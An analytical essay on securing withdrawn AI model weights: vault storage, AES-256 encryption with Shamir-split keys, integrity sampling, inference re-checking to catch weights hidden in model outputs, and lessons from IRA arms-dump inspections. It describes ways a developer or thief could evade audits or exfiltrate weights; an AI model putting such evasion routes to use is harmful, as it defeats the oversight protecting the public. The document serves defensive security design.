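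A gigabit link could deliver Kimi K3 in an afternoon, but the sending and receiving sites would both have to open a connection fast enough to copy out everything they store. The SL5 draft requires staff to use encrypted physical media for transfers this large. RAND's 2024 recommendations were stricter. At the highest security level, a drive leaving the isolated network should hold no more than a hundredth of the full weights. The exception was a sealed device that could run the model without letting anyone extract the weights, and RAND knew of no such device. A site that followed RAND's rules would therefore have to break one of them to let a custodian collect its weights.

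Because the drive is encrypted, transporting it is less risky than transporting a crate of rifles, but the courier, the staff who handle the key and the equipment at both ends all become possible targets for a while. The developer's old drives also need secure handling. RAND's 2026 guide calls for companies to store retired hardware securely, record every change of hands and physically destroy the hardware.

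Whether moving a model to a vault is worthwhile depends on how long it will stay there. Suppose the move carries a one-time risk of 0.5 percent and lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent at the developer to 0.2 percent in the vault. The yearly reduction of 0.8 percentage points would offset the risk of the move in seven and a half months, or fifteen months if the model has to travel back. Over the nineteen days of the Fable 5 recall, the vault would have reduced the risk by about 0.04 points, a twelfth of the risk of a single journey. A vault therefore makes little sense for a short recall, even if it is ready to use, and becomes attractive only for models that will stay in storage for years.

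### What the buildings cost

No published cost estimate for such a vault appears to exist, but figures for ordinary data centers give a rough idea. According to the Security Industry Association (SIA, 2025), builders traditionally spent 1 to 1.5 percent of a data center's construction budget on physical security, and many projects now need more. For a site that costs $1 billion, the traditional share is $10 million to $15 million. The rest goes to land, the building, power, cooling and fire suppression.

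A vault for files needs very little power and cooling, so most of its cost would be security, which is a small part of the cost of a normal data center. Minnesota requested $14.13 million for secure data centers in fiscal year 2018, according to its budget document *Securing the State Legislative Request*. Prices have risen since then, and Minnesota wasn't planning for an attacker with a billion dollars. A vault might cost tens of millions of dollars, but this is only a guess.

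One vault would save a lot on guards if separate sites had to hire them specially for the withdrawn models. Keeping two guards on duty around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or 8.4 full-time jobs before holidays and illness. Twenty sites would need 168 full-time jobs. But large developers and cloud companies already guard their data centers because of the models they still sell, so adding one more safe costs them very little. A vault saves the most for small developers whose own premises would need expensive work.

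A custodian might also avoid construction by renting a room that already meets the government specifications the SL5 draft relies on. UN teams do something similar when they set up a temporary site in a school or warehouse. If the models never arrive, the custodian can give up the room instead of being left with an empty site, as the UN was in Mali.

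## Encrypting the files and dividing the keys

A custodian can leave encrypted model weights with their developer and take away only the key, whereas UN planners had to guard fighters wherever the fighters were. A key for AES-256, the strongest version of the most widely used cipher for stored data, is 32 bytes long, and the Kimi K3 download is about 49 billion times larger.

The central site then has to guard only a few small devices, and the developer can't restart the model alone, which removes the main weakness of leaving the files in place. Nepal's fighters could have forced open the locked containers beside them, but a developer can't break a sound cipher by trying every key. A machine testing a billion billion 256-bit keys a second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to get through them all.

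### Sealing a model where it is

The advice from RAND to encrypt stored weights suits a company that guards its own files and therefore holds its own keys. With withdrawn weights, the key has to leave the company. A careful sealing might go like this:

1. Everyone who will hold part of the key inspects a computer that has no network connection. The computer generates a new random key and encrypts the weights.
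2. Inspectors record the hashes of the original file and the encrypted one.
3. A second offline computer decrypts the encrypted file, and the inspectors check that the result has the original's hash.
4. The first computer divides the key into shares. Each holder stores one in a tamper-resistant device, which wipes its memory if somebody tries to open it.
5. The holders rehearse recovery by bringing their devices together and opening the file once.
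6. The developer erases every readable copy while inspectors watch, and the holders destroy the memory of both computers.

The developer could erase the readable copies sooner, but a mistake in dividing the key would then make the model unrecoverable. Later rehearsals should use a dummy file with its own key, because each rehearsal with the real key briefly puts the whole key on a single machine.

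Inspectors can't leave the third step for a later visit. Without the key, they can check the encrypted file's hash but not its contents, so a developer that had encrypted a file of random numbers would pass every hash check.

A custodian can also encrypt a model in pieces. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a file format that gives each weight matrix its own key. The custodian could encrypt the list of keys with one master key and divide only the master key. To replace it, the custodian would re-encrypt a short list instead of terabytes of weights, though anyone who had copied the old list could still open it with the old master key.

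The first computer is the weak point because it holds the whole key for a while. A dishonest developer could save the key instead of a readable copy of the model. The key is 64 characters long when written out, so it fits on a slip of paper, and copying it would leave no large transfer in a network log. Encryption therefore makes cheating during the sealing easier to hide, so the holders need to inspect that computer very carefully.

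### How to divide a key

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method of dividing a key in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). He pointed out that keeping a key in one well-guarded place is the most secure arrangement, but a single breakdown, death or act of sabotage can make the key inaccessible. Extra copies of the key, like spare copies of a model, reduce the risk of loss but increase the risk of theft. Ordinary locks are impractical too, because a cabinet that any six of eleven scientists can open, but no five can, needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

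Shamir's method splits a key into any number of shares and sets a threshold for how many are needed to recover it. Fewer shares than the threshold reveal nothing about the key. For a threshold of two, the shares are points on a straight line, because it takes two points to determine a line.

A small example uses arithmetic modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17, so that 19 becomes 2. Suppose the secret is 5. A computer picks a random slope between 0 and 16, say 3, which gives the line 5 + 3x. The shares are the points on the line at x = 1, 2 and 3:

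- the developer gets (1, 8);
- the government gets (2, 11);
- an independent body gets (3, 14).

The secret is the line's value at x = 0. If the developer and the government combine their shares, they see the line rise from 8 to 11 in one step, so its slope is 3. One step back from 8, the value is 8 − 3 = 5, which is the secret. The developer and the independent body see a rise of 6 in two steps, which gives the same slope and the same secret.

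From its own share, the government knows only that the line passes through (2, 11). For every possible secret from 0 to 16, exactly one slope fits. A secret of 4, for example, would need a slope of 12, because 4 + 2 × 12 = 28, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 17. Since the computer picked the slope at random, all 17 secrets are still equally likely after the government sees its share.

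The remainders are essential. If the scheme used ordinary whole numbers, with a slope of zero or more, the government could work out from 11 = secret + 2 × slope that the secret is odd and no greater than 11, leaving six candidates instead of 17.

The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Shamir Secret Sharing* explains that higher thresholds replace the line with a curve that has more random coefficients. A real key needs a prime number larger than 2²⁵⁶ instead of 17, and each share is then about as long as the key.

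The basic method doesn't detect a false share. If the developer supplied 9 instead of 8, combining it with the government's share would give 7, which is the wrong key. The file wouldn't open, but neither party could prove whose share was false. The third holder could show that the developer's was, because its own share and the government's would still recover the right key.

### Who should hold the shares

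With three holders, the threshold determines who can open the file and how easily the key could be lost. In the table, each share has an invented 1 percent risk per year of being copied by a thief and the same risk of being destroyed by accident, and all these events are independent.

| Shares needed | Who can open the file | Thief gets enough shares in a year | Accidents leave too few in a year |
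|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 of 3 | Any holder alone | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| 2 of 3 | Any two holders | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | Only all three together | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

A thief would also need the encrypted file. The two-person rule in the SL5 draft depends on guards and locks, but a threshold of two key shares still holds if those fail.

Requiring two of the three key holders to act together is probably the best choice for most models. It prevents the developer from secretly restarting the model and the government from taking it for itself. If one holder refuses to cooperate or goes bankrupt, the other two can still act. In a recall like that of Fable 5, the government and the developer could agree to restore the model without waiting for anyone else.

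However, those two could also agree to use the model secretly over the independent body's objections. The custodian could prevent this with a weighted scheme, which Shamir illustrated with a company president who holds more shares than the other executives. If the independent body gets two shares, the others get one each, and the threshold is three, opening the file requires the independent body and at least one other holder. But this gives the independent body a veto, and if it loses both its shares, nobody can ever open the file.

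Shamir warned that vetoes can paralyze a group. Requiring all three shares gives every holder a veto, so a single bankruptcy or failed device could make the model permanently inaccessible. That risk may be acceptable for a model its developer withheld as unsafe, but requiring all three shares would be a poor way to keep a model that somebody has promised to preserve.

Three holders in one country may not be fully independent. If the government is one of them and can legally compel the other two to hand over their shares, it effectively has all three. Placing a share abroad would help, but an order like the US recall of June 2026 might forbid a foreign holder from helping to open the files.

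Companies and governments have some experience with joint control. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by Anthropic, Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and OpenMined, an organization that builds privacy software. They placed an Anthropic model and the institute's biology questions in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer. Each side could block any computation but could not see the other's material. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours. The trial tested joint control over a brief evaluation, which is much easier to maintain than joint control over ten years of storage.

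Over ten years, a thief might steal one share early and another much later. If nobody replaced any shares, the two-of-three risks of theft and loss in the table would each grow to about 2.6 percent. Shamir proposed changing the shares regularly without changing the key. In the example, a computer could pick a random line through zero, such as 4x, and each holder could add that line's value to its share. The shares become 12, 2 and 9, which lie on the line 5 + 7x, and nobody has to reassemble the secret.

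A thief who combined the developer's old share with the government's new one would get 14, which is the wrong key. But any two shares from the same year still recover the right one, so the holders must destroy their old shares. Replacing the shares every year and checking that every device still works would keep each ten-year risk to about 0.3 percent.

### Copies made earlier and models in use

Encrypting one copy of a model leaves any earlier unencrypted copies readable, so inspectors have to search for them as thoroughly as they would before moving the model to a vault.

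Running a model also exposes its weights, because ordinary AI chips work on the decrypted numbers. According to *CloakLM* (2026), theft is a particular danger while a model is serving users, because companies run models on rented chips and in shared data centers, and the same weights stay in use for millions of requests. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind recommends encrypted processing and access that lasts only as long as somebody needs it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes hardware that would keep weights in protected custody and could also help countries verify one another's commitments, but cautions that this is not a complete solution.

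Sealing therefore works best for models that nobody needs to run. Fable 5 would not have qualified during its recall, because researchers were probably still running it. If the holders open a sealed model for a test, they should afterwards encrypt it with a new key and erase the old encrypted copies, in case somebody recorded the old key.

### How long the encryption will last

A thief who copies an encrypted file can keep it until somebody finds a way to break the cipher. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available" (press release quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). A custodian can re-encrypt its own copy with a better cipher but can't protect the stolen one.

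The NSA's warning mainly concerned public-key cryptography, which lets people agree on a key over a network or sign a document. AES is a symmetric cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt a file. A custodian needs a symmetric cipher to encrypt the weights, and public-key methods only to send key shares over a network or sign records.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed on December 5 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat and didn't affect the post-quantum standards, which the US standards agency NIST released in 2024 to resist quantum computers. Both companies nevertheless now plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, a move that had been several years away.

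The two companies did not name the weakened methods. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the NSA's list of methods to look for that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure most web connections, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He considered larger curves and RSA, an older public-key method, usable only as a stopgap. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, cautioned that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving one out doesn't imply it is insecure. Valsorda's reading seems more likely given the urgency of the advice, but a custodian doesn't need to settle the question, since better methods are available.

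The post-quantum standards have also come under attack. Anthropic separately published results on structured lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum method for agreeing on keys. According to SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), using these results would take a quantum computer larger than the universe.

The evidence on AES is more reassuring. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that Claude Mythos Preview had improved an attack on a shortened version. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reported that the attack reaches seven of the ten rounds of scrambling in AES-128 and is 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessor, but still needs an impractical amount of chosen data. AES-256 has a longer key and 14 rounds. Meta's researchers had a similar result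 with AEGIS-128L, another symmetric cipher. EconoTimes' *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (2026) reported that they used AI to help extend a test of a weakened version to four rounds, twice as many as before, but found no weakness at full strength.

*LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) argues that designers of symmetric ciphers deliberately remove the mathematical structure that an attacker could exploit, whereas most public-key methods depend on such structure. Aumasson also predicted that language models would not break any established scheme, including public-key ones. That prediction looks too confident after December, but his narrower argument about symmetric ciphers has held up so far.

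A custodian should therefore encrypt the weights with AES-256 and have people carry the shares by hand, which avoids public-key methods. If shares must travel over a network, the custodian can use ML-KEM-1024, the version the NSA requires for national security systems. The custodian should also choose the devices that hold the shares carefully, because the NSA has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

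In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) concluded from the episode that being able to change ciphers quickly may matter more than choosing the perfect one. Re-encrypting Kimi K3 at one gigabyte per second would take 26 minutes, but getting the key holders into one room would take longer.

The encryption may need to last only a few years, until freely available models catch up and a stolen model loses most of its value to a thief. By comparison, the NSA has secrets that it wants to protect for 75 years or more, according to SMBlog. A model that is good at breaking codes could need longer protection. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes an Axios report that AI companies told the government they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials fear China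 could steal their work.

For a few such models, a custodian could apply Shamir's method to the weights themselves instead of the key. Each share would be as large as the model, so three shares of Kimi K3 would take up about 4.7 terabytes, which is still cheap to store. A thief with one share would have only random numbers, and no future computer or mathematical discovery could turn them into a model. The randomness would have to come from a physical source, because a software generator could have weaknesses. The custodian would also need three guarded sites, and the developer could no longer keep the whole file.

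## Auditing stored weights with resident or visiting inspectors

Encryption and divided keys make a stored model hard to steal or restart, but somebody still has to check that these protections are working. An auditor may want to know whether the file is intact, whether anybody has used the model, whether other copies exist, and what the model can do. An inspector with a disk reader can check the file's integrity in a couple of hours, but testing what the model can do requires a cluster of AI chips.

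Resident inspectors work at the storage site all year, while visiting inspectors come for a few days. A vault would normally have residents, since it needs permanent staff anyway, and in-place holding would normally rely on visitors. But a custodian might post a resident at the developer with the most dangerous models, and developers might send their own visiting auditors to a vault.

### Is the file intact?

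The simplest check is to hash the whole file and compare the result with the recorded hash. A hard drive that reads 200 megabytes a second can read the Kimi K3 download in 2 hours and 10 minutes. Reading twenty models of 5.6 terabytes each, one after another, would take six and a half days. Resident staff could do that every month, but a visiting team probably couldn't.

A team with less time can test a random sample. Suppose the custodian divided the file into blocks at the sealing and recorded a hash for each, and somebody has since altered 1 percent of the blocks. A randomly chosen block then has a 99 percent chance of being sound. The chance that 300 random blocks are all sound is about 4.9 percent, so the test finds at least one altered block with a probability of about 95 percent:

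1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951

*Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, describes this kind of random check for files that a customer leaves with a storage company. In its example, if 1 percent of a file's blocks are missing, reading 460 random blocks detects the loss with a probability above 99 percent. The number of blocks needed hardly depends on the size of the file. Kimi K3 would fill 1.56 million blocks of one megabyte, and inspectors would still need to read only 300 to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent loss.

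The inspectors can carry one hash instead of 1.56 million by using a Merkle tree. A computer hashes every block, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. The inspectors keep that last hash, and the site supplies the 21 or so others needed to check any given block against it.

Sampling often misses small changes. If somebody has altered one block, a sample of 300 blocks will include it about once in 5,200 audits, and Ateniese and colleagues warn that one changed bit may ruin an encrypted file. They propose adding spare blocks, which a computer can use to repair damage too small for the sample to catch. In one of their designs, with 12 spare blocks for every 128 and a sample of 1,137 blocks, an attacker had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying data unnoticed. The spare blocks would add about 146 gigabytes to Kimi K3.

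Inspectors can also run the check remotely. The owner attaches a mathematical tag to each block beforehand. When inspectors challenge the server about certain blocks, it replies with a little over a kilobit of data that combines those blocks and their tags. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) still uses random sampling from this line of work. But an unplugged drive can't answer a remote challenge, and a correct answer proves only that the server can access the file, not where the file is stored. The original tags also rely on the same mathematics as RSA, which is a poor choice for ten years of storage after this December's warnings, but a hash tree avoids that problem.

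I expect a full hash to be worth the wait for a handful of models, and sampling to be better for large collections and quick checks between visits. Neither resident nor visiting inspectors have much of an advantage here. Residents would notice damage sooner, but that helps only if a second copy exists to repair the first.

### Has anybody used the model?

Running or copying a model leaves every bit of the file unchanged, so inspectors have to look for traces elsewhere.

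Inspectors can check access logs for misuse, but the people best placed to misuse a model are often the ones who can edit its logs. A custodian can make editing harder by including in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that nobody can change an old entry without changing all the later ones. An inspector who records the latest hash in January can tell in July whether anyone has rewritten the log up to January, but not whether anyone has rewritten entries made since. A resident inspector who records the hash every evening reduces the period in which changes could go undetected from six months to a day.

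The devices that hold the key shares can keep a better record if each one counts how often it has released its share and signs the count with a private key that never leaves the device. If enough of the counts are unchanged between two visits, nobody has opened the sealed file in the ordinary way during that time. However, inspectors can trust the signed counts only if they can trust the devices, and a developer with an unencrypted copy elsewhere wouldn't need the devices at all.

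It is harder to find out whether a company is running a withdrawn model somewhere among its thousands of chips. Most research on this concerns international agreements, where one government wants to check what another is doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper drawing on 18 expert interviews, describes six layers of checks. Three use hardware: security features built into AI chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. Whistleblower programs and interviews need little preparation, but much of the hardware had not been built or tested under attack when the paper appeared.

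The paper covers work that occupies thousands of chips for months, such as training a leading model. Running a stored model takes far fewer chips. Nine chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each can hold Kimi K3's weights, with some memory left for running the model. Even if sensors could measure the activity of a 10,000-chip data center to within 1 percent, they could miss the use of 100 chips. The RAND researchers acknowledge this gap. They think only the chip features and the network taps might reveal such small uses, because sensors are too imprecise and there may be no whistleblower when few people know.

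*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, saves snapshots of the chip's memory and compares them with the work the company declared. An enclosure could destroy the chip if somebody tampered with it. The paper estimated, first in 2024, that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Most of the other methods it reviews needed years of research. Until the technology is ready, it suggests, inspectors with physical access can often make up for the gap by counting chips and installing cameras.

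### Checking a server's answers

Inspectors can also test whether a server is running the model its owner claims. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a way to do this, developed to catch an attacker who controls a server and steals the weights by hiding pieces of them in ordinary-looking answers.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and picks each one partly at random. The random choices come from a starting number called a seed, so the same model with the same prompt and seed should give nearly the same answer twice. The check works like this:

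1. The company logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate, trusted server takes a secret random sample of the logged answers.
3. It feeds each prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the model and works out which token that copy would have picked at every position.
4. It flags tokens that an honest run would have been very unlikely to produce.

Honest runs differ slightly because chips round numbers differently depending on how they group their work. In the experiments, these differences left the choice open for about 2 percent of tokens. A thief who wants to stay hidden can exploit only those choices. The third step takes less computation than generating the answer again, since the trusted server can process a finished text in one pass.

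The researchers tested the method on four openly available models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the largest model, they limited the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic, with a false-alarm rate below 1 percent. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a busy server by hiding it in the traffic would take more than 200 days, compared with about one day without the method.

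The same check could expose a developer that serves a withdrawn model under a newer one's name. In a companion project, some of the same researchers could tell a model from a compressed version of itself within 300 tokens, so a different model should be easy to spot. But an auditor of withdrawn weights would have to rely on the developer to log honestly. If the developer ran the old model on an unlogged machine, the auditor would have no answers to check. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that nobody steals a drive or leaks data by another route. They designed the check for the standard way of generating text, but many companies now use a faster one.

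Zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the details. They give the strongest guarantee of the methods considered, but for models of Llama 2's size they took hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. Other methods compare the model's internal signals with those of a trusted copy, but a company could cheat by writing any text it liked, running the model over it afterwards and submitting the matching signals.

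| Method | What it can reveal | Main weakness | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals and key counters | Somebody opened this copy | No evidence about other copies | Usable now |
| Chained access logs | Who opened the file, and when | Recent entries are open to rewriting | Usable now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret use that staff know about | A few loyal people can keep quiet | Usable now |
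| Re-running logged answers | A server is not running the declared model | Useless for unlogged machines | Tested on four open models |
| Signed records from AI chips | What each chip ran | Chips and their suppliers may be untrustworthy | Simple versions common, full version unsolved in 2025 |
| Network taps | Data that chips exchange | Strongest versions need new hardware | Mostly at the design stage in 2025 |
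| Power and other sensors | Large undeclared workloads | Small uses disappear in the error | Mostly at the design stage in 2025 |

Most of this is unnecessary in a vault without AI chips, because nobody can run a model there. Inspectors only have to check whether anyone has removed a drive from its safe or connected it to a reader. At a developer's site, the chips may be in the next room, and a resident inspector who can walk in on any day is much more likely to notice unrecorded use than a team that visits twice a year.

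### The sealed arms dumps in Northern Ireland

There is a good precedent for auditing dangerous things where they are stored. Northern Ireland's 1998 peace agreement was in trouble two years later because the Irish Republican Army (IRA) had not disarmed. In May 2000 the IRA offered to let two outsiders inspect some of its hidden weapons. They were Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, and Cyril Ramaphosa, who later became president of South Africa. The IRA would keep the weapons, and the inspectors would return regularly to check them.

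In *Report on the First Inspection of IRA Weapons Dumps*, Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa (2000) wrote on June 26 that they had seen a substantial amount of weapons and explosives, safely stored. They wrote that they had ensured the arms "cannot be used without our detection", but didn't explain how. The Irish Times' *Peace process bolstered as IRA opens arms dumps to inspectors* mentioned speculation about a special seal. In *Ramaphosa's long journey into Irish history*, O'Kane (2000) thought wax and electric currents unlikely, leaving concrete as the remaining possibility. The inspectors seem to have used ordinary plastic seals. In The Presidency's *President Ramaphosa mourns passing of former Finnish President Ahtisaari* (2023), Ramaphosa remembered counting weapons and placing "plastic seal strappings through and around them".

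The inspectors went back twice. *Report on the Second Inspection of IRA Weapons Dumps* (Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa, 2000) states that they requested the October visit themselves and that nobody had tampered with the dumps. They planned the next visit for early 2001, but rural travel restrictions during a foot-and-mouth outbreak delayed it. *Report on the Third Inspection of IRA Weapons Dumps* (Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa, 2001), dated May 30, reports that everything was again undisturbed. Their job ended that October, when the IRA began putting weapons permanently out of use, according to The Irish Times' *Arms inspectors resign*.

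Seven months passed between the second visit and the third. A seal is useful in such a gap because inspectors can still see a broken strap, however late they arrive. But late discovery would be more serious for weights than for rifles. If someone had removed rifles in November, the police could have started looking for them in May. Someone who copied a model in November could have sent it anywhere by May, and there would be no way to get it back.

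The IRA controlled nearly everything about the visits. O'Kane reported that it drove the inspectors in a vehicle with blacked-out windows. The Irish Times' *Martti Ahtisaari obituary* (2023) describes three journeys from safe houses to two dumps, by van, by car and once in the wooden trailer of a tractor. The number of dumps is uncertain, since O'Kane counted three and the inspectors wrote only of "a number of" them.

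The inspectors could vouch only for the arms that the IRA chose to show them, and they never claimed otherwise. Their mandate was to inspect certain dumps, not to estimate how many others there were. Unionist critics were unimpressed, and the deputy leader of the Democratic Unionist Party called the first inspection a "stunt". The inspections also didn't end the deadlock over disarmament, and the IRA didn't put most of its weapons beyond use until 2005. The Irish Times nevertheless credited the inspectors with creating movement on a poisonous issue, and that is about as much as one should expect from an audit of a few sites selected by the party being inspected.

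### Do other copies exist?

Every audit has to repeat part of the original search for copies, because a developer may have found an old backup or made a new copy since the last audit. The inspectors can limit this to storage the company has bought, large transfers in the logs, and engineers who have joined or left since then. As with the first search, visiting inspectors are better placed to do this than inspectors stationed at a vault.

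In Northern Ireland, the total number of weapons remained in question for many years after the inspections. Upshaw, in *How Peace Came to Northern Ireland*, explains that nobody could verify it, partly because the armed groups had splintered. The IRA had received much of its arsenal from Libya in shipments that were comparatively easy to inventory, but loyalist groups had bought weapons piecemeal, and a former member told Upshaw that even their own leaders "didn't know what people had". The commission that oversaw disarmament acknowledged in its final report in 2011 that active armed groups still had a variety of arms.

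A developer with one controlled storage system resembles the IRA in this respect, and one whose research teams make their own copies resembles the loyalists. The second developer's managers may sign a declaration in good faith and still be wrong. Inspectors should therefore interview engineers as well as executives, and give them a confidential way to report copies later. Even so, fewer people are likely to know about a hidden copy than about a secret training run, because one person can copy a file, while a training run involves hundreds.

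### What can the model do?

Inspectors can find out how a model behaves only if someone runs it. They can't learn this from the hash, the seals or the logs, and nobody can reliably read a model's abilities from the numbers in its file. A vault built only for storage therefore needs AI chips beside the weights, or permission to send the weights to a site that has them.

Questions about a model may come up years after it has left service. Researchers may discover a new way around its safeguards, or a court may ask whether it would have treated an applicant differently if one fact had changed. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, point out that records can show what a model decided but not how it would respond to a new question. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documents for ten years and automatic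 logs for at least six months, but it doesn't require them to keep the model in working order.

The model's replacement is a poor substitute for it. Siddiqui had given several models the same 50 cases to approve or decline, and Ku later compared a version of Llama with the model its hosting company recommended as a successor. Their decisions differed in 19 of the 50 cases, with the older model approving 23 and the newer one 6. The two ran with different settings, which may account for some of the difference, and 50 cases is a small sample. But when each model repeated its cases three times, its decisions were almost always the same, so chance probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

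The weights alone may not be enough to reproduce an old decision. Rinberg and colleagues note that the same open model can perform differently at different hosting companies, probably because of differences in software, numerical precision or the template that wraps each prompt. A custodian should therefore also store several small files that are easy to forget: the software, the settings, the standing instructions and, for a product like Fable 5, the separate classifiers that screened its requests.

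Even when inspectors have everything they need, a behavioral audit can show that a model has a dangerous capability but can't rule one out. A model that fails to write a working cyberattack in testing might succeed with a better prompt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the science of such tests as being in its early stages.

Resident inspectors with their own chips would do this work best, because good experiments take weeks and lead to further experiments. A visiting team can avoid the expense of a cluster by borrowing the developer's chips. But the developer's staff may see which weaknesses the team is looking for, and the team has to make sure it is testing the stored model. A secure enclave can help by computing the hash of the weights it has loaded and signing the result. The paper warns that current chips may not protect such an enclave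 from a well-equipped state.

### Giving researchers access

Outside researchers will also want to study retired models, and a custodian can grant generous access to most of these models. An old model that is no more dangerous than those anyone can download for free can stay on an ordinary server with a small number of users, much as Anthropic has kept Claude Opus 3 available.

Researchers could send questions to a model in special custody and receive only text. A million answers of 2 kilobytes each come to 2 gigabytes, or 0.13 percent of the size of Kimi K3. Someone who had taken over the server could hide stolen data in those answers, but even if stolen data filled every byte, the thief would have only that small fraction of the model. The custodian could also re-run a sample of the answers on a second machine, as Rinberg and colleagues propose.

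Some researchers need to study the signals inside a model as it runs, not just the text it produces. These signals can take up far more space than the text and may reveal more about the weights. The researchers should therefore send their programs to the model and take away only the results, after both the developer and the custodian have approved the code. The earlier trial with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute worked similarly.

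The key holders have to meet whenever somebody opens a sealed model, so it would be sensible to batch requests into one or two sessions a year. A vault could keep a few chips for these sessions in a separate room. Under in-place holding, the visiting team could combine the session with its regular audit. An urgent request from a court or a safety team would justify an extra session, but a custodian that grants many of these is in effect running the model and should guard it as a model in use.

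### Unannounced visits

Unannounced visits are valuable when the developer can remove the evidence. Suppose a developer secretly runs a withdrawn model for one week a year and then deletes every trace. If inspectors come four times a year on random days, they have about a 7 percent chance of arriving during that week. Monthly visits raise the chance to 21 percent and weekly visits to 63 percent. If the inspectors give a week's notice, the chance is practically zero. A resident inspector is there all year but can't watch every server.

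Seals and key counters work almost as well with announced visits as with unannounced ones, because the host can't easily restore them. A custodian with a small budget might therefore announce its routine checks of the safe and save the unannounced visits for the server rooms.

The inspectors in Northern Ireland could request a visit but could not make a surprise one, because they needed the IRA to take them to the site. Data centers have known addresses, so inspectors can arrive unannounced, but staff could still remove or hide weights while the inspectors wait at the gate. Overwriting a terabyte takes more than an hour on an ordinary drive, but someone can unplug a cable or erase an encryption key in seconds. The agreement should set a maximum wait, perhaps fifteen minutes, and treat a longer one as a failed inspection.

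### Depending on the host

Inspectors also depend on their host for equipment. If the developer supplies the computer, it could display the expected hash without reading the drive, but if the inspectors bring their own, the developer will worry that it could copy the weights. Encryption solves much of this problem, because inspectors without the key can safely hash the encrypted file on their own machine.

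Resident inspectors at a developer's site can gradually become dependent on the company. They eat in its canteen, rely on its staff to explain unfamiliar systems, and may hope to work there one day. After a year or two they may stop asking awkward questions. A custodian can rotate them and occasionally send a visiting team to repeat their checks. The staff of a vault are independent of the developer, but somebody has to audit them too, because they have the best opportunity to misuse the weights stored there.

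### Protecting trade secrets

Companies will resist inspections less if the inspectors learn little beyond what they came for, and the four questions differ greatly in how much else inspectors would learn by answering them. An integrity check on an encrypted file reveals almost nothing. Looking for other copies is the most intrusive, because purchase records and interviews with engineers can reveal products that the company hasn't announced. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends keeping verification narrow and not making whistleblowers' reports public.

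The Northern Irish inspectors kept the details of their inspections private. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether they had made a full list of the weapons, the government replied that it was for the inspectors to decide what information they needed to hold, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 2000). The disarmament commission let each armed group choose whether to give up its weapons in public, and all but one chose to do so in private.

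This secrecy made cooperation easier, but it left the public to rely largely on the word of two respected men. An AI custodian could do somewhat better by publishing the date of each audit, the hash of the encrypted file and whether the seals were intact, none of which would help a competitor. It would have to keep the locations and interview notes confidential. A resident inspector at a developer's site would inevitably learn more about the company's plans than one at a vault, who would see mainly encrypted drives. Companies may find this one of the vault's more attractive features.

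## Who runs the holding, who pays and how long it lasts

Someone has to employ the guards, inspectors and key holders, possibly long after the developer has lost interest in the model. The custodian could be the developer, a government, an independent trust or escrow agent (a third party that holds something under an agreement between others), or an international body. Any of them could run a vault or send teams to files left in place.

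### Four possible custodians

| Custodian | Main incentive | Legal powers | Skilled staff | If it fails or changes policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Protecting its property and keeping the option to use it | Owns the files | Already has them | Creditors or a buyer may get the files |
| Government | Public safety, but also military advantage | Can compel companies in its territory | Must compete with AI companies' pay | The next administration may reverse course |
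| Independent trust | Its reputation and its fees | Only those in its contract | Can hire them if its income is secure | Needs a successor named in advance |
| International body | Keeping its member states' support | Only those that states grant | Depends on what members will pay or lend | A powerful member may walk out |

The developer is the cheapest custodian and is good enough for most retired models. But it has less reason to prevent theft as a model loses commercial value. It is also a poor choice as sole custodian of a model withdrawn to stop the developer from using it.

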